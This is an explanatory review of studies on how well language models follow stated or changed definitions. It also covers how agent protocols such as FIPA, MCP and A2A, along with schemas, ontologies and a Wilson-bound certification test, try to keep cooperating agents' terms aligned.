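Another of their tests suggests that the models can work from definitions when the labels don't have familiar names. The researchers replaced the names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". The models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with definitions, but 0.15 with one example per label and no definitions. This may be an argument for meaningless codes like SNOMED CT's. An agent that received "R3" instead of "high-risk" would have to rely on the definition, but it would struggle to interpret the code if the definition were missing.

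### Training and examples can outweigh a definition

Developers often fine-tune a model on past decisions when its accuracy is too low. Halterman and Keith trained Mistral-7B on labelled reports of violence in Pakistan, together with the codebook, and its F-score rose from 0.53 to 0.82. This suggests that the model had learned to use the codebook.

Mishra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models in a similar way on each of the three collections, then repeating the swap. In all six cases, the models kept the original meaning more often than before fine-tuning, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only one case showed a reliable increase in how often the model followed the new definitions, and it was 2 points. Training had mainly strengthened the old link between texts and labels. An agent fine-tuned on last year's fraud decisions may therefore keep applying last year's concept after its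 developer edits the definition.

Labelled examples in the prompt also had a strong effect. For each text, Mishra and colleagues added the 8 to 20 most similar texts from the training data, with their labels. They then swapped the definitions of two labels, such as "protest" and "rally". When the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored 0.22 on the protest reports, measured against the new definitions. When the researchers relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, it scored 0.57, not far below the 0.68 it scored with nothing swapped. When they moved every definition in the codebook, matching examples raised the score from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the collection.

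Much of this improvement may come from copying the examples' labels. On the manifestos and the violence reports, a simple vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, without any language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral-7B. Randomly chosen examples gave lower scores than similar ones. Retrieved examples may therefore help little with a kind of case that none of them resembles, which is where agents most need a definition.

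A codebook can also protect a model against misleading examples, but not reliably. Llama-3.3-70B received examples in which two labels were swapped. With only these examples, it switched 71% of its answers for those two labels on the manifestos. Adding the correct codebook reduced this to 9%. On the violence reports, the codebook reduced the figure only from 89% to 79%.

A single sentence can undo a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another for 870 word pairs. For example, after an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. But when an ordinary sentence about a mouse followed the instruction, the model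 again gave "mouse" the higher probability. Without the instruction, such sentences had little effect.

The experiment measured only next-word predictions in one mid-sized model, but agents often work under similar conditions. For example, a developer defines "high-risk" once in the standing instructions, and the agent then reads many messages in which people and other agents use the term in its everyday sense.

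### Moving a boundary

Real disagreements rarely involve two swapped labels. The policy agent and the execution agent disagree only about where "high-risk" ends, so a written definition would have to move that boundary.

This is harder to measure than a swap. Suppose a developer gives the execution agent a definition that covers all seven payments the policy agent would flag. If the execution agent ignores the definition and keeps flagging only three, it will still be right about six of the ten payments. It would be wrong about payments 4 to 7, which are the only ones that show whether it follows the definition.

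Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, came close to such a test. They had nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, label online comments as toxic or not, and sometimes gave them a definition from a different project. Some of these definitions were narrower, such as one for hate speech that requires an attack on someone's identity, and others were broader, such as one for online games that covers any disruptive behaviour. The definitions systematically shifted the models' answers. The models' stated confidence did not fall, so it gave no sign that they were applying the wrong definition.

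The right definition had a limited effect. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning corrected 34.8% of the errors that models made when they had only the name of the task. Errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. A few of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Halterman and Keith closely read samples of political texts and judged that 4% to 10% of the human labels were wrong.

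GPT-4 seems not to have applied a slightly altered definition of "entailment" in one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests. The correct definition required the second sentence to be necessarily true if the first was, while the altered one required only that it be possibly true. If GPT-4 had applied the looser definition, it would have labelled many more pairs "entailment" and matched the answer key less often. Its score was 0.83 with both definitions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Slightly wrong definitions did lower its score in other tests, by 0.07 on mental health posts and 0.08 on hate speech.

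Halterman and Keith tested models on an exception that no model could have learned in training. They added a note that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to some documents. A model passed if it rejected the category only when both the note and the elephant were present. The two small models they tested did poorly.

A clause about a particular kind of case can work better than a general definition. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*) built definitions of hate speech from interchangeable parts and tested them on three small models. Llama-3 did best with no definition on two of three datasets. But Mistral-7B's error rate on harmless sentences that look hateful fell from 35% to 23% when it was told that attacks on a person's character or opinions do not count as hate speech. For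 the payment agents, a sentence about expired identity documents might help more than a longer definition of risk.

### Newer models, with and without the definition

Some, but not all, recent models follow a stated definition much more reliably, at least in a simple test. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) tested models on 1,244 human-written questions, each with a prompt that gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, followed it on only 63.0%.

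The study is mainly about what happens when the definition is missing. Contracts, manuals and online communities often define a term in one place and use it in many others, and a model may see only part of the text. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause will probably conclude, wrongly, that the distributor must report a similar name that is not on the list. When Wu and Xiao used search software to pick eight passages from a contract, the passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

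The researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group so that they could control what each term meant, then wrote multiple-choice questions about the terms. The table shows the error rates when the model was given no definitions.

| Kind of term | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
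| Common word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Both models did better on invented words than on familiar words with a new meaning. A model has to work out an invented word from the context, whereas a familiar word already suggests a meaning. Giving GPT-6 Astra a short explanation of each term reduced its overall error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%.

### Why the errors are hard to notice

A common way to catch a model's mistakes is to ask again and compare the answers. Wu and Xiao tried this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which got 229 of 761 questions wrong without definitions. They asked each question ten more times, with some randomness in the answers. On 93 of the 229, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142 (62%). Voting failed to correct 65% of the errors on redefined common words, compared with 43% of those on words with their usual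 meaning. Voting can correct occasional slips, but here the model consistently applied the wrong concept.

Confidence was no better as a warning of wrong answers. The researchers measured how often a wrong answer would get a higher warning score than a right one, where chance would give 0.5. For redefined common words, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56 and low stated confidence scored 0.46. Another model, Jev, reports a confidence score with each answer. That score was a more useful warning when Jev had explanations of the terms, rising from 0.64 to 0.82 across all the invented vocabulary. The study does not report these checks for GPT-6 Astra.

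A second model offers limited protection because its errors tend to overlap with the first model's. DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. Two agents from different companies could therefore read "Trademarks" in the same broad way and see no disagreement.

Comparing a model's own explanation of a term with the written definition gives some indication of how well the model will apply that definition. Casanova and colleagues asked models what makes content toxic and measured how close each explanation came to a project's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to do better on that project's comments, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between projects. Wu and Xiao found that a similar comparison picked out their deliberately redefined words almost perfectly.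 On real glossaries from Reddit communities, though, it barely predicted which terms a definition would help with.

### How much the source definition repairs

The definition has to come from the source. Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash three kinds of explanation for the invented vocabulary.

| Text added to the prompt | Correct answers | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
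| None | 69.9% | | |
| Definition from the source | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Explanation that a model drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own explanation, without the source | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

Some of this improvement may come from definitions that share words with the correct option. On 180 questions without this overlap, the source definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%. Asking an agent to define its terms before it starts work may therefore make its meanings more explicit without improving its accuracy.

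Real contracts were harder. Without definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 contract questions wrong. Adding definitions fixed 163 of these errors but made 83 right answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%. A contract definition may refer to material elsewhere, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

Faulty questions probably account for some of the rest. Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys, and when one of the researchers checked nine contract questions, six were invalid or unsupported by the source. Those nine were not a random sample, since most were chosen because two checking models disagreed about them. On a separate set of 671 questions built around contract definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the definition's original wording and to 90.3% with a model's paraphrase. An agent that summarizes a definition before passing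 it on may therefore lose some of the definition's benefit.

It is less clear how often this matters in everyday work. Adding definitions changed scores by about one percentage point at most on two public tests of contract reading, but neither test was designed around defined terms.

### What nobody has shown for the strongest models

Mistral-7B followed 10.8% of the new definitions on the protest reports, and GPT-6 Astra followed 99.8% in the simpler test. Model strength explains part of this gap, since GPT-6 Astra also did far better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on identical questions. But the simpler test also gives just one word a new meaning, while the protest test rearranges a whole codebook and asks the model to choose among up to 49 labels. No model took both tests, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the task.

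| Change to the prompt | Strongest models tested in these studies |
|---|---|
| New meaning for a single word | GPT-6 Astra |
| Definition withheld, then supplied | GPT-6 Astra on invented vocabularies, GPT-5.6 Terra on contracts |
| Definitions swapped between labels | Llama-3.3-70B on whole codebooks, GPT-4 on small sets of labels |
| Codebook entries in a different order | Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters |
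| Narrower or broader definition | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 |
| Examples that contradict the definition | Llama-3.3-70B |

The most important gap in the evidence for cooperating agents is whether models follow a definition that makes a familiar term narrower or broader. The contract questions come closest to testing this, because a definition like the one for "Trademarks" narrows a familiar word, but their answer keys are too uncertain to settle the question. A direct test would give a model like GPT-6 Astra a definition that changes which payments count as "high-risk" and score only the payments whose correct label changes. Such a model would probably do much better than Mistral-7B, but it is harder to guess whether it would do so with a long codebook, old examples and a stream of messages that use the word loosely.

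A model that followed a definition perfectly would still make the errors that come from the definition itself. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), by the researchers who ran the swapped-label test, separates mistakes in applying a definition from mistakes caused by an incomplete one, and argues that a more accurate model cannot correct the second kind. A definition of "high-risk" that mentions "serious loss" but gives no amount would be incomplete in this way, like the SNOMED CT definitions that leave human coders without diagnostic criteria.

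## Shared vocabularies and clarification in agent protocols

Agents from different companies rarely share a prompt, so neither developer can ensure that both agents define a term the same way. The agents do share a protocol, the set of rules for the messages they exchange. Researchers have long tried to make protocols also establish shared meanings for the terms in those messages.

### FIPA's ontology field

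In 2002, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, published a language for messages between agents. Each message had a "performative" that gave its purpose, such as REQUEST, INFORM or PROPOSE. Another field named the ontology that defined the message's terms. In this language, the policy agent might send a REQUEST to flag high-risk payments, with "payment-risk" as the ontology.

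If the execution agent used a different ontology, this field would show that the vocabularies differed, but not how to translate between them. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, therefore call it merely a label and argue that FIPA named the problem without solving it. That criticism is a little unfair. *G2CP* (2026), a newer protocol proposal, notes that FIPA also provided for ontology services and for negotiating the language of a message's content, though in practice systems often struggled to work together.

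Like ontologies, FIPA's performatives caused difficulty. FIPA defined them by the agents' beliefs and intentions, so an INFORM message implied that the sender believed its content, but a receiver cannot inspect another program's beliefs. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for scientific instruments, concludes that these definitions were impractical to implement and verify in production systems.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

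The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another, do not use FIPA's formal ontologies. An MCP server offers a list of tools, and the agent's model decides which ones to call. The current MCP specification requires each tool to have a name and a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts, but an explanation in ordinary language is optional.

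Suppose the payments company offers a tool called `flag_payment`, which takes a payment number and a category that must be "high-risk" or "routine". The server can reject a call with a misspelt category or a missing number. But for payment 4, the policy agent would send "high-risk" and the execution agent would send "routine", and the server would accept both.

Tool names can cause a similar problem. MCP expects them to be unique only within one server, so an agent connected to two servers may find two tools called `search`. The specification recommends adding a prefix to tell them apart. The agent still has to work out from the descriptions what each tool searches.

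A tool can also request a missing value or confirmation. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, a server can do this by returning "input_required" with its questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes forms that go to the user through the client, with an optional schema for checking the answers. A form can include a fixed list of choices, so a booking tool could offer JFK, LaGuardia and Newark when someone asks for New York. This version is still current, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next one for 30 March 2027.

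*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), lists four things that A2A standardises: the card that describes an agent, the task, the message and the finished product. An agent that delegates a task cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. It can choose a partner by reading the skills on the card. Ghumare considers the card's examples closer to product copy than to documentation. A card listing "screening for high-risk payments" would not show which payments that agent counts as high-risk.

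An A2A task can pause in a state called INPUT_REQUIRED when the agent needs more information. The A2A documentation page *Life of a Task* recommends using this state when a client asks to change an earlier result and the agent can't tell which result the client means.

According to Yuan and colleagues, A2A explicitly supports clarification and shared context and partially supports verification, while MCP offers little or no support for any of the three. This seems too harsh on MCP's support for clarification, since *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that MCP's June 2025 version already supported questions to users. Both protocols therefore let an agent ask which Springfield a traveller means, but neither can make it notice that it should ask. The GPT-4o agents in the pipelines Huang and colleagues tested never did.

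A2A requires each request to state which version of the protocol it uses, and a server treats a request without one as version 0.3. A2A has no comparable field for the version of a definition that the sender is using, although developers could add one through the protocol's extension mechanism.

### Agreeing on a schema first

Fleming and colleagues at Cisco propose a "semantic layer" that would add this information. Before starting a task, two agents agree on a schema that lists the concepts and tasks of one domain and the details each task requires. In their example, an agent has the request "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday from LAX".

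| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a schema | One agent lists the schemas it supports, the other picks one, and the first confirms the choice | Both adopt version 2.1 of a travel schema |
| Bind the message | Software matches the request to the schema's fields | "LAX" becomes the origin, and "next Tuesday" becomes 4 November 2025 |
| Detect a problem | The software looks for required fields without one clear value | "New York" could mean several airports |
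| Ask | It sends a query that names the field and the unclear value | Destination, "New York" |
| Proceed | The reply fills the field | The agent books a flight to JFK, for instance |

The version number keeps both agents on the same text even if someone publishes version 2.2 during the session. If a message contains a concept that the schema doesn't define, the agents negotiate a meaning and can add it to the schema, much as agents in the ANEMONE design extended their shared vocabulary.

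The example also shows how a mistake could get through. Fleming and colleagues warn elsewhere that an agent might wrongly assume "next Tuesday" means the nearest one, but in the example the software converts the phrase to 4 November without asking. If the traveller meant 11 November, the wrong date would still pass the check because 4 November is a valid date.

### How the semantic layer performed

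Fleming and colleagues compared three ways of handling a request, using Claude Sonnet and a weaker open model, Gemma. In one, the model had to guess. In another, it could first ask a question in its own words. In the third, which used the semantic layer, the model marked each field as clear, ambiguous or missing, and the software asked about every field that was not clear.

The requests came from two public collections. One has 2,002 general-knowledge questions, of which 1,172 have more than one reading. The other has 330 flight bookings, of which 57 leave the choice of airline open.

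| Correct answers | Guess | Ask freely | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions, Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Ambiguous questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Clear questions, Sonnet | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Clear questions, Gemma | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bookings with no airline, Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Bookings with no airline, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |
| Complete bookings, Sonnet | 23% | 33% | 66% |
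| Complete bookings, Gemma | 29% | 52% | 86% |

When Sonnet was free to ask for clarification, it did so for at most one in ten ambiguous questions, because it averaged 1.10 calls per ambiguous question and asking takes at least one extra call. With the semantic layer, both models asked about practically every ambiguous question and almost none of the clear ones.

Other systems probably won't match that record. The schema listed candidate readings for each question, and a question with several candidates is ambiguous almost by definition. A system that answers open-ended questions would seldom have such a list in advance.

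A second experiment tested whether the gain came from the schema or from the extra exchange. The researchers removed the candidate values and ran Sonnet again on all the flight bookings and 300 of the general-knowledge questions. On the ambiguous questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% that Sonnet reached by guessing. Without the candidate values, Sonnet asked for clarification on every question, even the clear ones. It is unclear why asking helped so little, since the program that replied always gave the right answer.

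Removing the list left accuracy at 72% on bookings where the customer named no airline. A model can detect that omission without a list of the eight available airlines. The problem is a missing fact rather than a word that the two sides understand differently. The semantic layer also raised Sonnet's accuracy on complete bookings, which required no clarification, from 23% to 66%. Much of the gain on flights therefore probably comes from having the model fill in named fields one at a time.

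The number of model calls also depended on the task. On the bookings with no airline, the semantic layer needed one call, compared with about three when the model asked freely. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, it needed two, compared with 1.10 for Sonnet and 1.31 for Gemma.

The biggest limitation is that the responder is idealised, whereas real travellers may not know which New York airport they want, or may reply with another vague phrase such as "the main one". The researchers also ran each test only once, without significance tests. Their scoring accepted any answer that contained the correct one or was contained in it, so "New York" would count as right when the answer was "York". They did not check this rule against human judgement. They also did not examine security, including attempts to poison a schema.

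Neither collection tests concept mismatch directly. A careful reader could find several meanings in an ambiguous question, but in the payments example, each agent finds only one meaning of "high-risk" and detects no ambiguity.

### Ontology-grounded tools in factories

Identifiers for machines pose a simpler problem, because each one should refer to a single thing. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a temperature sensor with three names: TT-4201 to the process engineers, %IW64 in the controller's program and ReflowZone4 in the production software. Shaw and Gaines would call this correspondence. An agent that reads all three names may treat them as separate sensors.

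Chethan, who works for Siemens, observed three sources of "semantic drift" on a platform with several agents:

- Agents had different tools. One access point offered four and another offered none, so two agents could give structurally different answers to the same question.
- Nothing kept the agents on one version of the definitions. One could use the first version of a list of stations while another used the second.
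- Agents could write identifiers as free text, so the same place might appear as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area".

Only the second of these leads directly to concept mismatch. If the new version inserted a station near the start of the line and renumbered the rest, the two agents would use "S4" for different machines. Chethan did not measure how often any of the three caused an error, and tested the remedy on a different system.

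The remedy is an ontology in a loose sense, a file of lists and links that describes the stations, products, failure codes and rules of one factory. Software uses it in three operations. "Resolve" checks every identifier an agent sends, rejects unknown ones and returns a list of valid choices. "Contextualize" adds what the file records about the station, such as its failure codes and the regulations that apply. "Annotate" attaches this context and the file's version number to the result. All agents in a session must use the same version.

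An early failure shows why the first check matters. Someone asked an agent about defects at the bonding station, whose identifier was S4. The agent searched for "BOND-1", which did not exist, and got no results. It then reported that the station's quality was excellent, although the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

Chethan then tested the remedy with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on simulated data from six kinds of operation, including aerospace, drug manufacturing and warehousing. For each kind, the model answered 12 everyday questions, one for each of 12 tools. In one condition it could write any text as an identifier, and in the other it had to choose from the list in the ontology.

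| | Free text | Ontology list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 72 | 72 |
| Invented identifiers | 31 (43%) | 0 |
| Correct results | 14 (19%) | 72 (100%) |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the other 27 free-text cases. In the table they are valid queries that returned nothing, but in the text 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned nothing. The paper also reports that three of the 14 correct results used an identifier that was right for a different industry.

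The last column is zero because the software blocks any identifier that is not on the list. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values, without any ontology, would probably have removed most of the errors. Ordinary tool schemas can already include such a list, which works like a required binding in FHIR. The experiment also did not test simpler remedies, such as putting examples of valid identifiers in the prompt. A stronger model might have invented fewer identifiers.

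The list can't stop an agent from choosing a station that is valid but wrong. S4 is the bonding station in the aerospace file and the tablet press in the drug file, so an agent with the wrong file could send "S4" and pass the check. The extra context might make this mistake easier to spot, but only Chethan judged its value, without a formal procedure.

### Whether shared ontologies cost too much

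The effort required to build and adopt shared ontologies helped keep earlier agent systems in the laboratory, but Petrova and colleagues argue that the main obstacle was that agents could not do enough useful work to justify adopting complex standards. If that is right, an ontology that was not worth the effort in 2002 could be worth it today, even if the effort is the same.

Language models probably also make matching terms and drafting new ones much less work, judging by the matching tests by Lushnei and colleagues and the mapping tool in Korean hospitals, although people still have to check the results.

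Chethan also reduced the work of building the ontology by leaving out formal logic. Each factory's file has 700 to 770 lines, and an engineer can write one without knowing description logic. Writing a file took four to eight hours once the facts were known, and research on the industry added one to three days. Without formal logic, the software can look up whether S4 exists but can't deduce that an uncertified operator may not work there. It also can't find hidden contradictions like the one that left the lymphokine concepts empty.

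These estimates come from small, invented factories. Five of the six had six stations, whereas a real plant can have thousands of pieces of equipment. Chethan also defined every label and so knew what each one meant. In an old factory, someone would first have to find out what years of undocumented names refer to, which Chethan expects to be a harder project in many cases.

Language models may save the least work on reaching agreement. Two business units can define "cycle time" differently. One might start timing when a part enters the machine, and the other when the previous part leaves. Chethan's system assumes that they have already agreed on a definition. A model could draft a definition in seconds, but one unit would still have to change its reports and targets.

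*G2CP* avoids translation between agents by having them all work on one shared graph of things and the relations between them. Software and experts identify once, while building the graph, which names refer to the same thing. Specialised agents then follow different kinds of link in the graph. This should suit a single organisation, but competing companies would first need to agree on whose graph their agents should use.

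Yuan and colleagues point out that without a shared vocabulary, developers have to put the missing meanings into prompts, wrappers and task-specific code. For a few agents exchanging a few terms, that could still take less work than an ontology.

### Which option, and where the boundary lies

A schema is most useful when a label has a few distinct meanings that someone can list. "New York" could mean JFK, LaGuardia or Newark, and the reply "JFK" settles which. A schema helps less with "high-risk", because the two agents disagree about which cases a single meaning covers.

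Suppose the payment agents adopt version 1 of a payments schema, in which the risk field can be "high-risk" or "routine". The policy agent instructs the execution agent to flag high-risk payments. The execution agent finds "high-risk" in the schema and marks the field as clear, so it doesn't ask for clarification. The agents share a label, a field and a version number, but they still disagree on payments 4 to 7. Travel schemas have the same weakness. If a field offers "morning" and "afternoon", one agent might count a 12:15 flight as a morning flight while another does not.

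The designer of a schema can write the boundary into it. For instance, a rule could define a payment as "high-risk" if it is at least three times the customer's usual amount, and both agents would then have to flag payment 5. But "usual amount" needs a definition too. If a customer's payments averaged $100 over the past year and $200 over the past month, a new payment of $450 is 4.5 times the yearly average but only 2.25 times the monthly one, so two agents that follow the rule correctly could reach opposite verdicts.

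Specifying the average over the previous 12 months would fix this. The rule would then be exact enough for an ordinary program to apply, so neither language model would have to interpret "high-risk" in such cases. Developers are more likely to need a model for terms that can't be defined that exactly, such as "suspicious" when it describes a customer's explanation for a payment. A schema can include that label and a written definition, but each model still has to decide which explanations the label covers.

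## Testing whether agents use a term alike

Developers can test whether two agents apply a word like "suspicious" to the same cases, even though nobody can write an exact rule for it. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues proposed a protocol for this. Two agents judge the same cases, a public log records their verdicts, and a term passes if the agents contradict each other rarely enough. For decisions that matter, the agents then use only the terms that passed.

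### Meaning as a pattern of verdicts

The idea comes from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who imagined a linguist translating the language of an isolated tribe without a dictionary or an interpreter. The linguist can observe only which situations lead a speaker to agree with a sentence. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine, Willard van Orman* defines a sentence's "stimulus meaning" for a person by the kinds of stimulation that would lead the person to agree with it.

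For an AI agent, the stimulation is a case, such as a payment record. The agent says that the term applies, that it does not apply, or neither, and these verdicts make up the term's stimulus meaning for that agent. The stimulus meaning is close to the term's extension but covers only the cases tested. The method does not require comparing definitions or looking inside the models, so it can work for agents with completely different designs.

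Quine's linguist starts with sentences that relate fairly directly to what the speaker perceives, such as "It's raining". Judging whether a customer is "high-risk" is less direct because it also depends on the customer's history, so the test records have to include that history.

### How a term passes

The protocol keeps three counts for each term:

- the cases on which at least one agent took a side
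- k, the cases on which both agents took a side
- c, the cases on which they took opposite sides

The observed contradiction rate is p̂ = c/k, but the true rate could be higher if the sample happened to contain easy cases. The protocol therefore calculates an upper bound on the true rate, using a formula known as the Wilson bound:

u = (p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

Here z sets the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. The term passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and both agents take a side on a minimum share of the cases in the first count. That minimum was 10% in the simulations.

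Suppose the threshold is 5% and the agents contradict each other once in 100 comparisons. The numerator is 0.01 + 0.01353 + 0.02123 = 0.04476, and the denominator is 1.02706. The bound is therefore about 4.4%, and the term passes. With two contradictions in 100, the bound rises to about 5.9% and the term fails.

With no contradictions, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²), and a term still needs at least 52 comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons a term needs at this threshold. The last column uses an exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of contradictions.

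| Contradictions | Comparisons needed, Wilson bound | Comparisons needed, exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 153 |
| 5 | 202 | 208 |

The ten payments from the earlier example are far too few. The policy agent and the execution agent contradicted each other on four of them, so the upper bound on the contradiction rate for "high-risk" is 65%. Even if they had agreed on all ten, the bound would be 21%.

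Schoenegger and colleagues suggest disagreement thresholds of 2% to 5% where safety is critical and 10% to 20% for exploratory work. A stricter threshold leaves the agents fewer words to use and requires more testing. Meeting the 2% threshold takes 133 comparisons even if the agents never disagree.

Agents can still use failed terms for learning and low-stakes messages. The log is public and identifies every case, so an outsider can recalculate the bound and trace a contradiction to the case that produced it.

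### Results with simulated agents

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the protocol on pairs of simulated agents that shared six colour words. Each run used 400 cases to test the words and 600 to measure how often the agents contradicted each other afterwards. The threshold was 5%. The researchers added random errors by turning 5% of verdicts neutral and reversing 1% of the rest.

| Agents' policies | Contradictions, all terms | Contradictions, certified terms | Average number of certified terms |
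|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Different on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The remaining 2% disagreement comes mostly from the added noise. If each agent reverses 1% of its verdicts, two agents with identical policies will disagree on about 2% of cases.

This noise probably also explains why the identical agents lost more than a third of their vocabulary. A term with a true contradiction rate of 2% is well under the threshold but passes only about 40% of the time with 100 comparisons and 63% of the time with 200. The protocol can therefore reject many terms that the agents understand alike, and more testing would recover some of them.

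In 95 of the 100 runs with random policies, no term passed, which makes the drop from 40.7% to 1.8% less impressive. The average of 0.2 terms per run must come from the other five runs, at roughly four terms each. That is close to the figure for identical agents, so the two random policies may have matched in those runs. In the other 95, the protocol correctly showed that the agents had no vocabulary they could rely on, but it gave them no way to work together.

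### Results with language models

The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to moderate online content. They trained each version on 150 examples, with a different mix of labels to make the two policies diverge. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". Each term had up to 120 test cases, and the threshold was 6%.

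Of the six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, with contradiction rates of 0% and 2%. On 50 new cases, the two models contradicted each other 5.3% of the time when they used all six terms and 2.6% when they used only the two certified ones, a reduction of 51%.

The second figure comes from very little data. Two terms and 50 cases allow at most 100 comparisons, so if the researchers pooled them, 2.6% can represent no more than two contradictions. For two contradictions, the protocol's formula would give a bound of at least 7.5%, which is above the 6% threshold. "Sensitive" would probably have failed with one more contradiction, because three in 120 would have been too many.

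In messages to each other, the models could label a post benign or sensitive, but not harmful or in need of escalation, and a moderation team needs those last two labels most. If all six terms came up equally often, the four that failed had an average contradiction rate of about 6.7%, not far above the threshold. Some of them might have passed with a larger test or a slightly looser threshold.

### Retesting and renegotiation

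A passing result can go out of date when a developer updates one of the agents or when new kinds of cases appear. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore propose retesting every certified term on fresh cases at regular intervals and withdrawing any that no longer pass. Terms need more frequent retesting when the agents or their work change faster.

In a 50-step simulation, the researchers changed how one agent used a term at step 10. Without retesting, the rate of contradictions on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the changed term and brought the rate back to about 2%, but the average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5.

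Even the raised average of 4.6% was below the 5% threshold. If the certified terms came up equally often, one term with a contradiction rate of about 13% would be enough to raise the average to that level. An operator who watched only the overall rate would have seen no breach, so operators have to check each term separately when they retest.

To recover a lost term, the agents renegotiate its meaning. The agent that has made a judgment on more cases becomes the reference, the other agent adopts its interpretation of the term, and both take the test again. In the simulation, this brought the vocabulary back to 4.0 terms.

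Schoenegger and colleagues call this only a sketch, and the rule for choosing the reference is questionable. It favours the agent that gives definite verdicts more often, which might be the less cautious one. If the execution agent gave more definite verdicts than the policy agent, its narrow reading of "high-risk" would become the reference, even though the company presumably wants the policy agent to set the policy.

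A language model may also struggle to adopt the other agent's reading, since many models do not reliably follow a changed definition. The second test should catch most failures, but repeated attempts make it less reliable. With 100 comparisons, a term whose true rate is exactly 5% has about a 4% chance of passing on a single attempt and a 31% chance of passing at least once in ten.

### How firm the bound is

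The paper states as a theorem that a certified term's true contradiction rate is below the threshold with at least the stated probability. The Wilson bound, which is approximate, does not quite guarantee this. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains that exact intervals guarantee a minimum level of confidence, while approximate ones can provide that level on average.

At a 5% threshold and 95% confidence, a term whose true contradiction rate is exactly 5% should pass no more than 5% of the time. With 52 comparisons and no contradictions allowed, it passes 6.9% of the time, because 0.95⁵² is 0.069. It passes 1.2% of the time with 86 comparisons, but 6.4% with 87, because the protocol then allows one contradiction.

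*A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) found similar variation in two-sided intervals. For samples of up to 100, the Wilson interval reached its stated confidence in only 58% to 61% of the combinations of sample size and true rate. The shortfall is usually small, however, and *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that the interval performs surprisingly well even for quite small samples.

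The exact bound fixes this flaw and needs only six or seven more comparisons in each row of the table above. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes this bound as often regarded as the "gold standard" but overly conservative. Developers who expect contradictions to be rare could also use an adjusted version of it. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) found that such versions performed better than the Wilson interval when the true proportion is close to 0 or 1.

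Dependence between cases is harder to correct. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on error bars for language model tests, assumes independent observations when it derives the Wilson interval. A hundred payments by one customer may provide little more information than a single payment, and c and k alone cannot show this.

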